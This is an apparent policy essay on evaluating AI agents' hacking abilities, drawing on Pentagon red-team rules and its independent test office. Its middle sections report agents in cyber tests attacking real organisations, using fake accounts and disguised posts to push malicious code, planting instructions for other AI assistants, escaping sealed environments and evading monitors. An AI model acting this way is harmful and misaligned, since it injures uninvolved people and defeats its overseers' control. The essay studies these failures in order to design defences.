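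That uncertainty grows quickly. Suppose the best estimate of the annual loss is $30 million, and each of the four quantities could be three times higher or lower. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the loss could be about nine times higher or lower, which gives a range of about $3 million to $270 million. The range is wider if the experts who overestimate the number of attackers also overestimate their success.

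Comparisons between models can be much more reliable than estimates of total loss. If a new model succeeds twice as often as an old one, and nothing else changes, it doubles the expected loss whether the starting figure was $3 million or $270 million. An official deciding whether the new model needs stricter safeguards may find that ratio more useful than either total. But often something else does change, because a model that halves the cost of an attack may also lead to more attempts.

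### Are completion scores more objective?

One objection to stating results as consequences is that completion scores are objective and comparable, while estimates of consequences depend on experts' opinions. A program can check whether an agent reached the database, and two evaluators who read the same log should agree. But two experts could easily differ by a factor of ten about what stealing its data would cost.

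The Department of War recognises this problem in its own exercises. It allows subjective adjustments to the likelihood score, and it warns that the longer a team waits to settle its impact scale, the greater the risk that it will inflate or deflate the numbers to suit a preconceived goal. An AI developer that wanted to release a model would be similarly tempted to describe a stolen database as a minor loss, while a security company might prefer to call it a catastrophe.

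Five-point scales also hide large differences. On the sample scale, an attack that delays the drones by three hours gets a 5, and so does one that stops them from flying at all. Averaging such scores, or treating a 4 as twice as bad as a 2, would imply more precision than the guesses have.

But completion scores depend on judgment too. AISI chose to divide The Last Ones into 32 steps and to end it at the database. The scores are also imprecise with ten runs, since 3 finishes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

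Even comparisons between models can be unreliable. In April, AISI put Mythos Preview's success rate on expert-level single-skill tasks at 73%. In AISI's later comparison, according to The Decoder, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The tasks or the runs had probably changed. GPT-5.5's score falls slightly above Mythos Preview's later figure but slightly below its earlier one, and AISI treats the difference as within the margin of error.

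The objection is right that completion scores should come first, because other evaluators can check them, but the consequences should be stated too. An official who restricts a model because it finished 6 runs in 10 has already judged the likely harm, perhaps without noticing. Other people can challenge that judgment more easily if it is written down with its assumptions.

Evaluators can make consequence estimates more trustworthy by setting the scale before they see the agent's results. People who run hospitals or factories should judge the effects on those organisations, and the AI developer should not have the final say. Evaluators should test the estimates where possible. For example, if a hospital's staff expect to keep working on paper for two days, a drill could check whether they can do it for two hours.

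### A report that gives both

A useful report would put the measured results first and the estimated consequences after them. For the two agents that attacked the online shop, ignoring the employee records, it might contain:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured on the range** | | |
| Runs that copied the database | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| True success rate, at 95% confidence | Below 26% | 7% to 65% |
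| Where the other runs stopped | All after step 8 | All after step 3 |
| Defenders and users present | None | None |
| **Estimated for real victims** | | |
| Loss to a similar shop | None from the steps it completed | $1 million to $4 million per success |
| Effect on a hospital | Staff lose trust in their accounts and reset them | Patient records stolen; one to three days of disruption |
| Source of the estimates | Tabletop with shop and hospital staff | Tabletop with shop and hospital staff |

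The estimated rows describe what would happen if the same attack worked, but the range can't show whether it would work on a hospital. The report should say so and not multiply the hospital's loss by a success rate measured on a simulated shop. It also needs to state the starting access and the computing budget.

Evaluators should keep the two parts separate instead of combining them into a single risk score, so that each can be updated without the other. If hospitals install better backups, their staff can lower the estimated disruption without anyone rerunning the agents. If a new scaffold gets A past the eighth step, the evaluators can update its success rate and keep the existing estimate of the harm from a stolen database.

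## What rules should bind an AI agent during a test?

An AI agent needs written limits on what it may attack, as a human red team does, but it also needs a network that stops it from exceeding them. Members of a red team have training, can phone someone when they are unsure, and may lose their jobs or face prosecution if they attack the wrong company. None of this restrains an agent. In summer 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed tests in which agents had attacked people or organisations that had no part in the tests.

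### How the Pentagon controls a staged attack

Rules of engagement are an agreement on what attackers may access and do during a test and when they must stop. They might let a team read a supply database but not change orders in it. A certified team needs both these rules and the network official's permission for each event.

Rules of engagement apply to one event, while US Cyber Command's standing ground rules apply to every red team on the department's networks. DoD Instruction 8585.01 describes the ground rules as governing how teams coordinate their operations, who may know about those operations and how teams report. Regional commanders also sit on boards that approve the missions for exercises and assessments of live networks.

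When a team attacks a live network, only a few people on the receiving side know about it, which keeps the test realistic. These people, called trusted agents, sign a non-disclosure agreement before they learn anything. Without permission, they can't reveal when the operation starts or ends, what it will target, or which addresses and usernames the team will use.

Someone has to know about the test, though, because defenders may otherwise treat a staged attack as real and shut down a network that a base depends on. Telling the two apart is called deconfliction. Suppose an administrator reports strange logins at 2 a.m. A trusted agent can check them against the red team's activity. If they match, the defenders can keep responding without learning that it is a test, and the trusted agent can keep the alarm from spreading. If they don't match, a real intruder may be on the network, and dealing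 with that takes priority over the exercise. Red teams therefore report their activities to the headquarters that defends the department's networks, and Cyber Command tracks them.

After the test, the team describes the weaknesses it found, the methods it used and any effects on the mission. The network's owner plans the repairs and resets the network. The reset includes destroying any list of the team's addresses and signatures, because defenders who kept the list could recognise the team in the next test without detecting any suspicious behaviour. The owner must then report that the reset is complete.

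### AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both were standard in its cyber tests.

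In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Mythos 5 across nine runs and 2 by Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the runs were Mythos 5's, about one in five of that model's total.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

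The agent also messaged real people to persuade them to run malicious code, and tried to plant instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might follow them. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts nearly succeeded and failed only because people were vigilant.

Some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. One had posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026). The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent, so the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow.

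The unsanctioned acts began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The acts had gone unnoticed for up to three days because AISI relied on its general security monitoring and had no monitor for the test itself.

OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But it didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet or forbid them to deceive real people. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

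A faulty prompt contributed to the problem in some runs by leading the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But other agents went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In all of Anthropic's incidents, the agents had internet access by accident. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

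The same contractor, Irregular, had built all four test environments. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the agents were allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's systems and collected passwords | Part of the exercise |
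| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | A simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | A simulation, until it realised the company was real and stopped |

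The Opus 4.6 case shows why an agent needs a working way to stop. The agent accidentally cut itself off from its target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run. The stop command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The agent tried to give up seven more times, but it also searched for other targets and attacked one.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, after a longer investigation, it said it had put too much trust in what the models claimed to believe. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The internal model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed that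 run.

### Which practices carry over

An AI evaluator can obtain a network owner's consent, as the Pentagon does, but that consent covers only the owner's network, and nobody can authorise an agent to attack the whole internet. Even if GitHub agreed to take part in AISI's test, the project's maintainer did not. Evaluators can copy a library of ordinary hacking tools onto the range beforehand for agents to use, which removes the main reason AISI gave for an open connection.

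AI tests should also have deconfliction contacts, as Defense Department tests do. The evaluator's security team, the company that hosts the range and the model's developer should each have someone who knows when a test is running and whom to call. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to notify the users the agents had contacted, but only after the incident. Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed, so an evaluator can't count on victims to report an intrusion.

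Automated monitors can also fail at deconfliction. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. Treating a real attack as an exercise is the most dangerous mistake that deconfliction is supposed to prevent. A monitor should assess each action by the system it reaches, regardless of what the agent writes about it.

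At least two people should have the authority to stop a test, so that one is always awake, and they should be able to end every run at once. At AISI, several agents had gone out of bounds, so ending only the run that set off the alarm would have been a mistake. The agent also needs a working stop command, which evaluators should try themselves before the first run.

Evaluators should keep logs for a long time, on a machine the agent can't reach. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it seven months later only because it still had the transcripts.

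Clean-up protects outsiders and keeps the measurements fair. If one agent leaves an account or a set of instructions on a shared system, the next agent gets help that evaluators didn't intend. Evaluators should restore the range from a clean copy before every run. If anything has escaped, they also have to find and remove it outside the range, which is slower and requires other companies' help.

### Why instructions aren't enough

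DoD relies heavily on its human operators. It expects the military services to train red teams in the legal requirements for their work. Trained operators also use good sense in situations the rules don't cover. Few would need a written instruction not to trick a stranger into running malicious code, and one who found a real company's customer records would probably stop and call the test director. When an AI agent does the testing, the legal risk falls on the people who run it.

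Clear instructions can still help a lot. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from a point where the model was about to deal with the real company, and varied what the model saw. With nothing changed, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real and long-established lowered the rate only to about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and in almost all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. An explicit note in the user's instructions that access was prohibited lowered the rate to zero.

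Other models may not respond so well. Anthropic found that stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour, though the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

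The number of runs also matters. A red team may attack a network once or twice a year, whereas evaluators may run an agent thousands of times. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of showing no harmful runs. The real risk was surely concentrated in a few badly configured tests, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's good record elsewhere.

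Evaluators therefore need technical limits that work even when the agent ignores its instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the agent works in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers check that isolation before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment, and they confirm that the challenge can be solved. During each run, a monitor given the permitted scope alerts a person and ends the run if the agent goes beyond it.

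Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions instead of statements of fact. If testers tell an agent "You do not have internet access" and it then finds a connection, it may treat whatever it can reach as simulated or permitted. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network.

AISI has made similar changes. It now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that the intended solution works. That November, its Zero Energy test ran without internet access. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

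But technical limits can fail too. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be sealed, and a more capable agent may find a flaw in a better-sealed one. Instructions are a useful second layer because an agent that follows them may choose not to go through an opening left by accident.

### Do detailed rules spoil the test?

Strict rules could make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because a criminal using it wouldn't give it a list of forbidden targets. If many intrusions begin with a deceived employee, an agent that isn't allowed to deceive anyone loses an important way in. Evaluators can restore that option by putting simulated employees on the range and letting the agent write to them.

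Rules can also make an attack easier. A list of permitted computers is a partial map of the network, and a rule against touching the backup server reveals that there is one. Evaluators can limit what the rules reveal by permitting a wide block of addresses, most of them unused, and forbidding everything else.

A harder problem is that detailed rules may reveal the test to the agent, which might then behave better than usual or hide what it can do. But companies hire human testers to attack real networks under similar written limits, so a scope document doesn't prove that the network is fake. Agents may recognise a test even without such rules. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's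 research.

Leaving out the rules would therefore add little secrecy, and telling an agent that nothing is real may be worse. In Anthropic's simulations of the summer's incidents, the model thought the situation was fake in some way in every run that included a severely harmful act. It might be better to tell agents to treat every system and person as real, though evaluators would have to test whether agents follow that instruction.

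Any remaining effect on measured ability is a reason to score ability and keeping to scope separately. Suppose evaluators run an agent 20 times with full rules and a monitor that ends a run at the first attempt to leave the scope:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reached the goal within scope | 11 |
| Failed, but stayed within scope | 4 |
| Monitor ended the run | 5 |

The agent kept to its scope in 15 of 20 runs, or 75%. Its success rate is less certain, because nobody knows how the other five runs would have ended if it had stayed in scope. The rate is 55% if all five would have failed and 80% if all five would have succeeded. Dropping them gives 11 of 15, or 73%, but that is probably too high, since agents may be more likely to leave the scope when they are stuck.

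On a range that is certainly sealed, evaluators could instead block the forbidden action, record it and let the agent continue, which would give them a complete result for both scores. This is riskier than Anthropic's rule of ending the run, because the agent gets more chances to find a gap, so a person should watch such runs live.

Evaluators can measure the effect of the rules by repeating the 20 runs on the same sealed range, giving the agent only the goal and the most basic limits. If the success rate rises from 55% to 90%, the runs with fewer rules give a better estimate of what a criminal could do with the agent. If it hardly changes, evaluators can keep the full rules with little effect on the estimate.

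### Tests of keeping to scope

Since the summer, developers and AISI have begun measuring whether agents stay within their limits. Anthropic gave its models a simulated challenge that they could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

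OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0.0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites the company's tests as evidence that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does.

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, and Mythos 5 had attempted one in July. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, Astra still exceeded its scope in a minority of cases when that scope was explicit.

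Both findings can be right, because the two tests gave agents different opportunities to break the rules. An agent might learn to leave an obviously forbidden server alone and still treat planting code in a public project as acceptable. Astra's zero is therefore reassuring for one kind of situation, and evaluators should not relax their network controls because of it. Task difficulty also matters. Sol went out of bounds in almost half of OpenAI's runs, but in only 1 of its 35 runs at AISI.

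XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether some newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. If it is awareness, a good score predicts little about behaviour on a real network. Bad scores are easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a harmful act in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a simulation, and a model may give the same justification on a real network, as Mythos 5 did.

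Reading an agent's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. Tests of whether an agent stays within scope should therefore record what it attempts rather than rely on its explanation.

### A one-page scope for an illustrative run

The scope below is for an invented test in which an agent attacks a simulated company. The staff running the test use this part:

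| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | 20 runs to measure how often the agent can copy the customer database |
| Target | One simulated network of 30 computers, restored from a clean copy before each run |
| Consent | Signed by the range's owner and its hosting company |
| People who know | Test director, duty security officer, and one contact each at the hosting company and the model's developer |
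| Authority to stop | The director or the duty officer, acting alone, can end all runs at once |
| Checks before the first run | Staff confirm that the network is sealed, the task has a solution and the stop command works |
| Records | Every command, message and connection, stored where the agent can't change them |
| If anything gets out | Stop all runs, keep the records, and tell those affected within 24 hours |
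| Afterwards | Remove everything the agent created, and report each attempt to leave the scope |

The agent sees only the left-hand column of the next part. Each instruction has a control behind it:

| Instruction to the agent | Control |
|---|---|
| Attack only the listed block of addresses. Treat every system and person as real. | The network blocks all other addresses |
| Do not use the internet. Use the tools in the shared folder. | The only outside connection is to the model, and the agent can't redirect it |
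| You may write to people on the company's own mail server. Do not contact anyone else. | The mail server can't send messages outside the range |
| Do not interfere with logging or monitoring. | Both run on machines that the agent can't reach |
| If you are unsure whether something is allowed, ask and wait. | A member of staff answers, and the time limit pauses |
| If the task seems impossible, or you reach something outside the list, use the stop command. | The command ends the run immediately and alerts the director |
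| Finish within 24 hours. | The system cuts off the agent at the limit |

Staff should answer the agent's questions only with "allowed" or "not allowed", because a longer reply could give it a hint about the attack. They should also record each question. An agent that asks before touching a system that may be out of scope has shown some of the caution the Pentagon expects of a human operator, and its score for staying in scope should reflect that.

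## Is the Pentagon's independent test office a model for AI evaluators?

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is a good model for the legal powers an AI evaluator needs, but its recent history shows how easily a government can weaken such an office. US law entitles DOT&E to see the department's records, approve plans for operational tests and report to Congress, while AI evaluators mostly need developers' permission to do similar work. However, in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense issued a two-page memorandum ordering a cut of about two-thirds in DOT&E's civilian staff.

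### The conflicts of interest behind the law

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. The *Fact Sheet* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight traces the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests.

People close to a weapon usually want it to pass its tests, because its maker wants the next order and the program manager wants to deliver on time. Section 139 of Title 10, the body of US law on the armed forces, sets up DOT&E to be independent of both the maker and the program manager, and section 4171 governs the tests. The table lists the main safeguards from PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* and the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, each with a conflict it helps to prevent.

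| Safeguard | Conflict |
|---|---|
| The President appoints a civilian director, regardless of party, and the Senate must agree | A serving officer might need a promotion from the service whose weapon failed |
| The President can remove the director, but must tell Congress why | An administration might quietly dismiss someone for an unwelcome finding |
| The director can take views straight to the Secretary | An official who buys weapons might hold back bad news |
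| The director can only advise on developmental testing | Someone who helped fix a design might be reluctant to fail it |
| The director decides which records the office needs | A service might hand over only the flattering data |
| Congress and the Secretary receive the annual report at the same time | The Secretary might soften it first |
| The maker's employees can't help conduct the operational test | They might steer the test around known faults |

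Under an exception to the last rule, the maker's technicians can support the weapon in the test if they will do the same job in combat. Section 4171 also generally bars a company that helped develop or test a system from setting the criteria for its operational test. Irregular, for example, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Under an equivalent rule for AI, it could continue that work but couldn't decide how an independent evaluator should score the same model.

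The program being tested pays for the tests from its own budget, as a company pays its auditor, but it can't choose a more lenient examiner.

### How a signature gives DOT&E leverage

A major weapon starts in low-rate production, which supplies a small number for testing and early use. It can't move to full production until it has completed initial operational testing, which can't start until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. Afterwards, the director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department can't make its final decision on full production until Congress has received the report.

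Suppose a program plans to test a missile launcher without a red team. Before testing begins, DOT&E's director can refuse to sign the test plan until it includes two weeks of attacks on a trained crew and its network defenders. The program manager then has to either pay for the red team or delay production.

An AI evaluator could use the same power to improve elicitation. A developer might propose a token budget too small to show what its model can do, and an evaluator whose approval was required could insist on a larger one. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can object that the budget was too small, but by then the model may be on sale.

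Section 4171 also says that an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or a study of design documents doesn't count as initial operational testing, so a program can't use one to replace the field test. A similar rule for AI could stop a developer from substituting a quiz about hacking for a test in which the model carries out an attack on a cyber range.

### What DOT&E can't stop

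DOT&E can't veto a weapon. Congress must receive its report before the decision on full production, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. The Secretary can buy a weapon that DOT&E has judged ineffective. The Secretary can also send a weapon into service before the report is ready, but the director must then report as soon as practicable.

The reports still have influence because Congress controls the Pentagon's budget. The defense committees must receive each report exactly as the Secretary received it, although the Secretary may attach comments.

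The strictest rules apply only to major programs. The Pentagon also has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, and in fiscal 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programs that use it. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff warned that the services could use the faster route to avoid required tests.

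### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also ordered the office's contractor support to end within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

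GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. The table adds up GAO's figures for civilian positions:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
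| Everything else | 79 | 25 | 36 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Military Times, also citing GAO, gives a starting figure of 126 authorised positions, which were probably counted differently. By either count, the office was still far smaller in January 2026 than before the order, though the cyber program had recovered most of its positions.

DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E dropped others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The list fell by 35% while civilian positions fell by 49%, so the average load rose from about 3.0 programs per position to 3.8. Staff told GAO they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise.

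The loss of contractors also showed that a legal right to data is of little use without practical access. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a contractor, managed DOT&E's test data, and when its work stopped, DOT&E's staff had trouble getting the data for about two months. They also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified work.

The order also removed senior deputies, whose rank, roughly equivalent to a two-star general's, had helped them in arguments with the services. DOT&E gave their duties to lower-ranking staff, who may find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate.

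GAO concluded that the cuts made it more likely that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops, but it didn't identify a case in which this had happened.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged Hegseth to reverse it and complained that, as of May, the department still hadn't given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

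### What the March 2026 report shows

DOT&E's annual report of March 2026 is only weak evidence that the office can still do its job. It runs to more than 340 pages and covers dozens of programs. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth's order had put in charge, wrote in it that DOT&E had maintained its objectivity and independence. But the report missed its legal deadline of 31 January. It also covers fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, so almost eight months of that year came before the cuts. The next report should be a better guide.

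Quade signed the report as "performing the duties of" the director. At least nine months after the order, the office still had no Senate-confirmed head, so one of the main legal safeguards wasn't operating.

By the end of July 2026, the department had taken DOT&E's annual reports off its public website. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable for some technical details, but DOT&E wrote these reports for the public and can already put sensitive findings in a classified version. The removal also gave little protection at first, because POGO found on 17 August that only the links were gone and the files were still on the site.

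### What Congress gave and took away

Congress responded in the defense authorisation act of December 2025. It required the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties, and to fund contracts with federally supported research centres that help with oversight.

The same act reduced DOT&E's leverage over software. Section 218, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, creates an alternative route for new software programs and any others the Secretary designates. These programs don't need initial operational testing under section 4171, and DOT&E can't require them to get approval before they test. In return, DOT&E gets unrestricted access to their raw test data and evaluates the programs continuously.

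This template suits AI models in one respect, because they change as often as other software and continuous access to every log would help an evaluator. But an evaluator who can't influence the test plan can analyse only the tests that the developer chose to run. If the developer tests its agent only on undefended networks, the evaluator can't learn from those logs how the agent would do against active defenders.

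Congress may also restore some of the office's seniority. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the office to have enough deputy directors from the senior civil service. The bill had not become law by July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

### Who controls AI evaluators?

AI evaluators differ widely in their independence, and none has DOT&E's combination of powers:

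| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish | Who can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Taxpayers; programs pay for their tests | The law | DOT&E must report to Congress | DOT&E can hold up full production by refusing a test plan |
| AISI | British taxpayers | Developers, voluntarily | AISI | The developer |
| CAISI and the federal framework | American taxpayers | Developers, formally by choice | The government | The Commerce Department has done so |
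| METR | Mostly donors | Developers, voluntarily | METR, with some redactions | The developer |
| Auditors of six companies | The companies | The companies | Unclear | Unclear |

AISI depends on developers for unreleased models and versions with safeguards off, though not for money. A developer that dislikes its findings could give it less access next time. So far, that risk hasn't stopped AISI from publishing unwelcome results, such as its finding that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. But AISI has no power over timing. Its Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI published its own safety report on the model.

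The American government has more power over releases, but its rules are less clear. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet in June, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

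The Commerce Department therefore has more power over an AI model than DOT&E has over a weapon. DOT&E follows a published procedure, but in November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which tests a model has to pass or whether a decision followed from the results.

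METR, a non-profit, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but its reviews depend on what the companies choose to show it. For a review published in March 2026, it received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI-run research was very low. METR could publish that criticism, but by then AISI had already tested Anthropic's more capable Mythos Preview.

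METR's October 2026 review covered Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Although the public couldn't see some of the examples, METR disclosed that they made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

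In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Similar statements could let the Pentagon withhold technical details without leaving readers to guess whether a missing passage contained the main problem.

The newest arrangement is formally the least independent. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, which gives auditors who want to keep their contracts a reason to be lenient. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

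Letting an AI company choose and dismiss its auditor is a bigger problem than having the company pay for the audit, since weapon programs pay for their own tests too. A government could instead collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor itself.

### A buyer's test and a seller's product

The Pentagon tests equipment that it buys, so if a radar fails, it can withhold the next order or demand repairs. An AI developer, by contrast, sells to millions of people, and the victims of an attack may not be among its customers. A hospital that has never paid for an AI model can still lose its records to an attacker who pays for one.

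DOT&E's power over full production therefore has no exact counterpart in AI. A government could create one by refusing to buy any model that an independent evaluator hasn't tested. This would influence companies that want government contracts, but a company with enough private customers could ignore it. To cover every leading developer, the government would have to act as a regulator and require a test before general release.

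Such a rule might be modeled on the step from low-rate to full production. OpenAI already gives approved security specialists less restricted versions of its models. A law could let a developer release a new model to a small group like this while the evaluator tested it, then require the evaluator's report before general release. The report would be advisory, as it is for weapons.

The comparison fails for models that anyone can download. The Pentagon can halt a production line or recall a faulty missile, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Section 4171 allows a weapon to enter service before DOT&E has reported on it, but evaluators should report on a downloadable model before its release.

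Frequent releases are another difficulty. A weapon program makes one main decision on full production, whereas an AI developer may release several models a year and change their safeguards in between. Testing every change would waste effort, but if the law covered only models with new names, a developer could avoid a test by calling a large change an update. A workable rule might require a new test when the developer's own evaluations show a large gain in ability, or when the developer loosens a safeguard against hacking.

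### Is an independent office too slow?

Critics have long accused DOT&E of slowing the purchase of weapons. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes an earlier effort by the House Armed Services Committee to scrutinize the office for that reason. Gilmore, then the director, replied that operational tests couldn't be made less rigorous to save time and money. Hegseth has taken the critics' side, saying in November 2025 that "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle."

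The critics' complaint is fair when testers join a program late. GAO has recommended involving testers early, and in the March 2026 report Quade proposed much closer cooperation among contractors, developmental testers and operational testers. But the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* warns that contractors and other advocates of a program often influence developmental testing. Early cooperation can save time as long as someone independent still approves the final test and judges the result.

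For AI agents, such a test needn't take long. AISI finished its Zero Energy runs of GPT-6.2 Astra within four days. Building the range took far longer, but AISI did that before the model arrived and can reuse it. A law requiring AISI to publish its results before the launch would have delayed OpenAI by about two weeks. That delay would have been a real drawback, especially for defenders who could use the model to find their own flaws, but it is short compared with the years that a weapon program can take.

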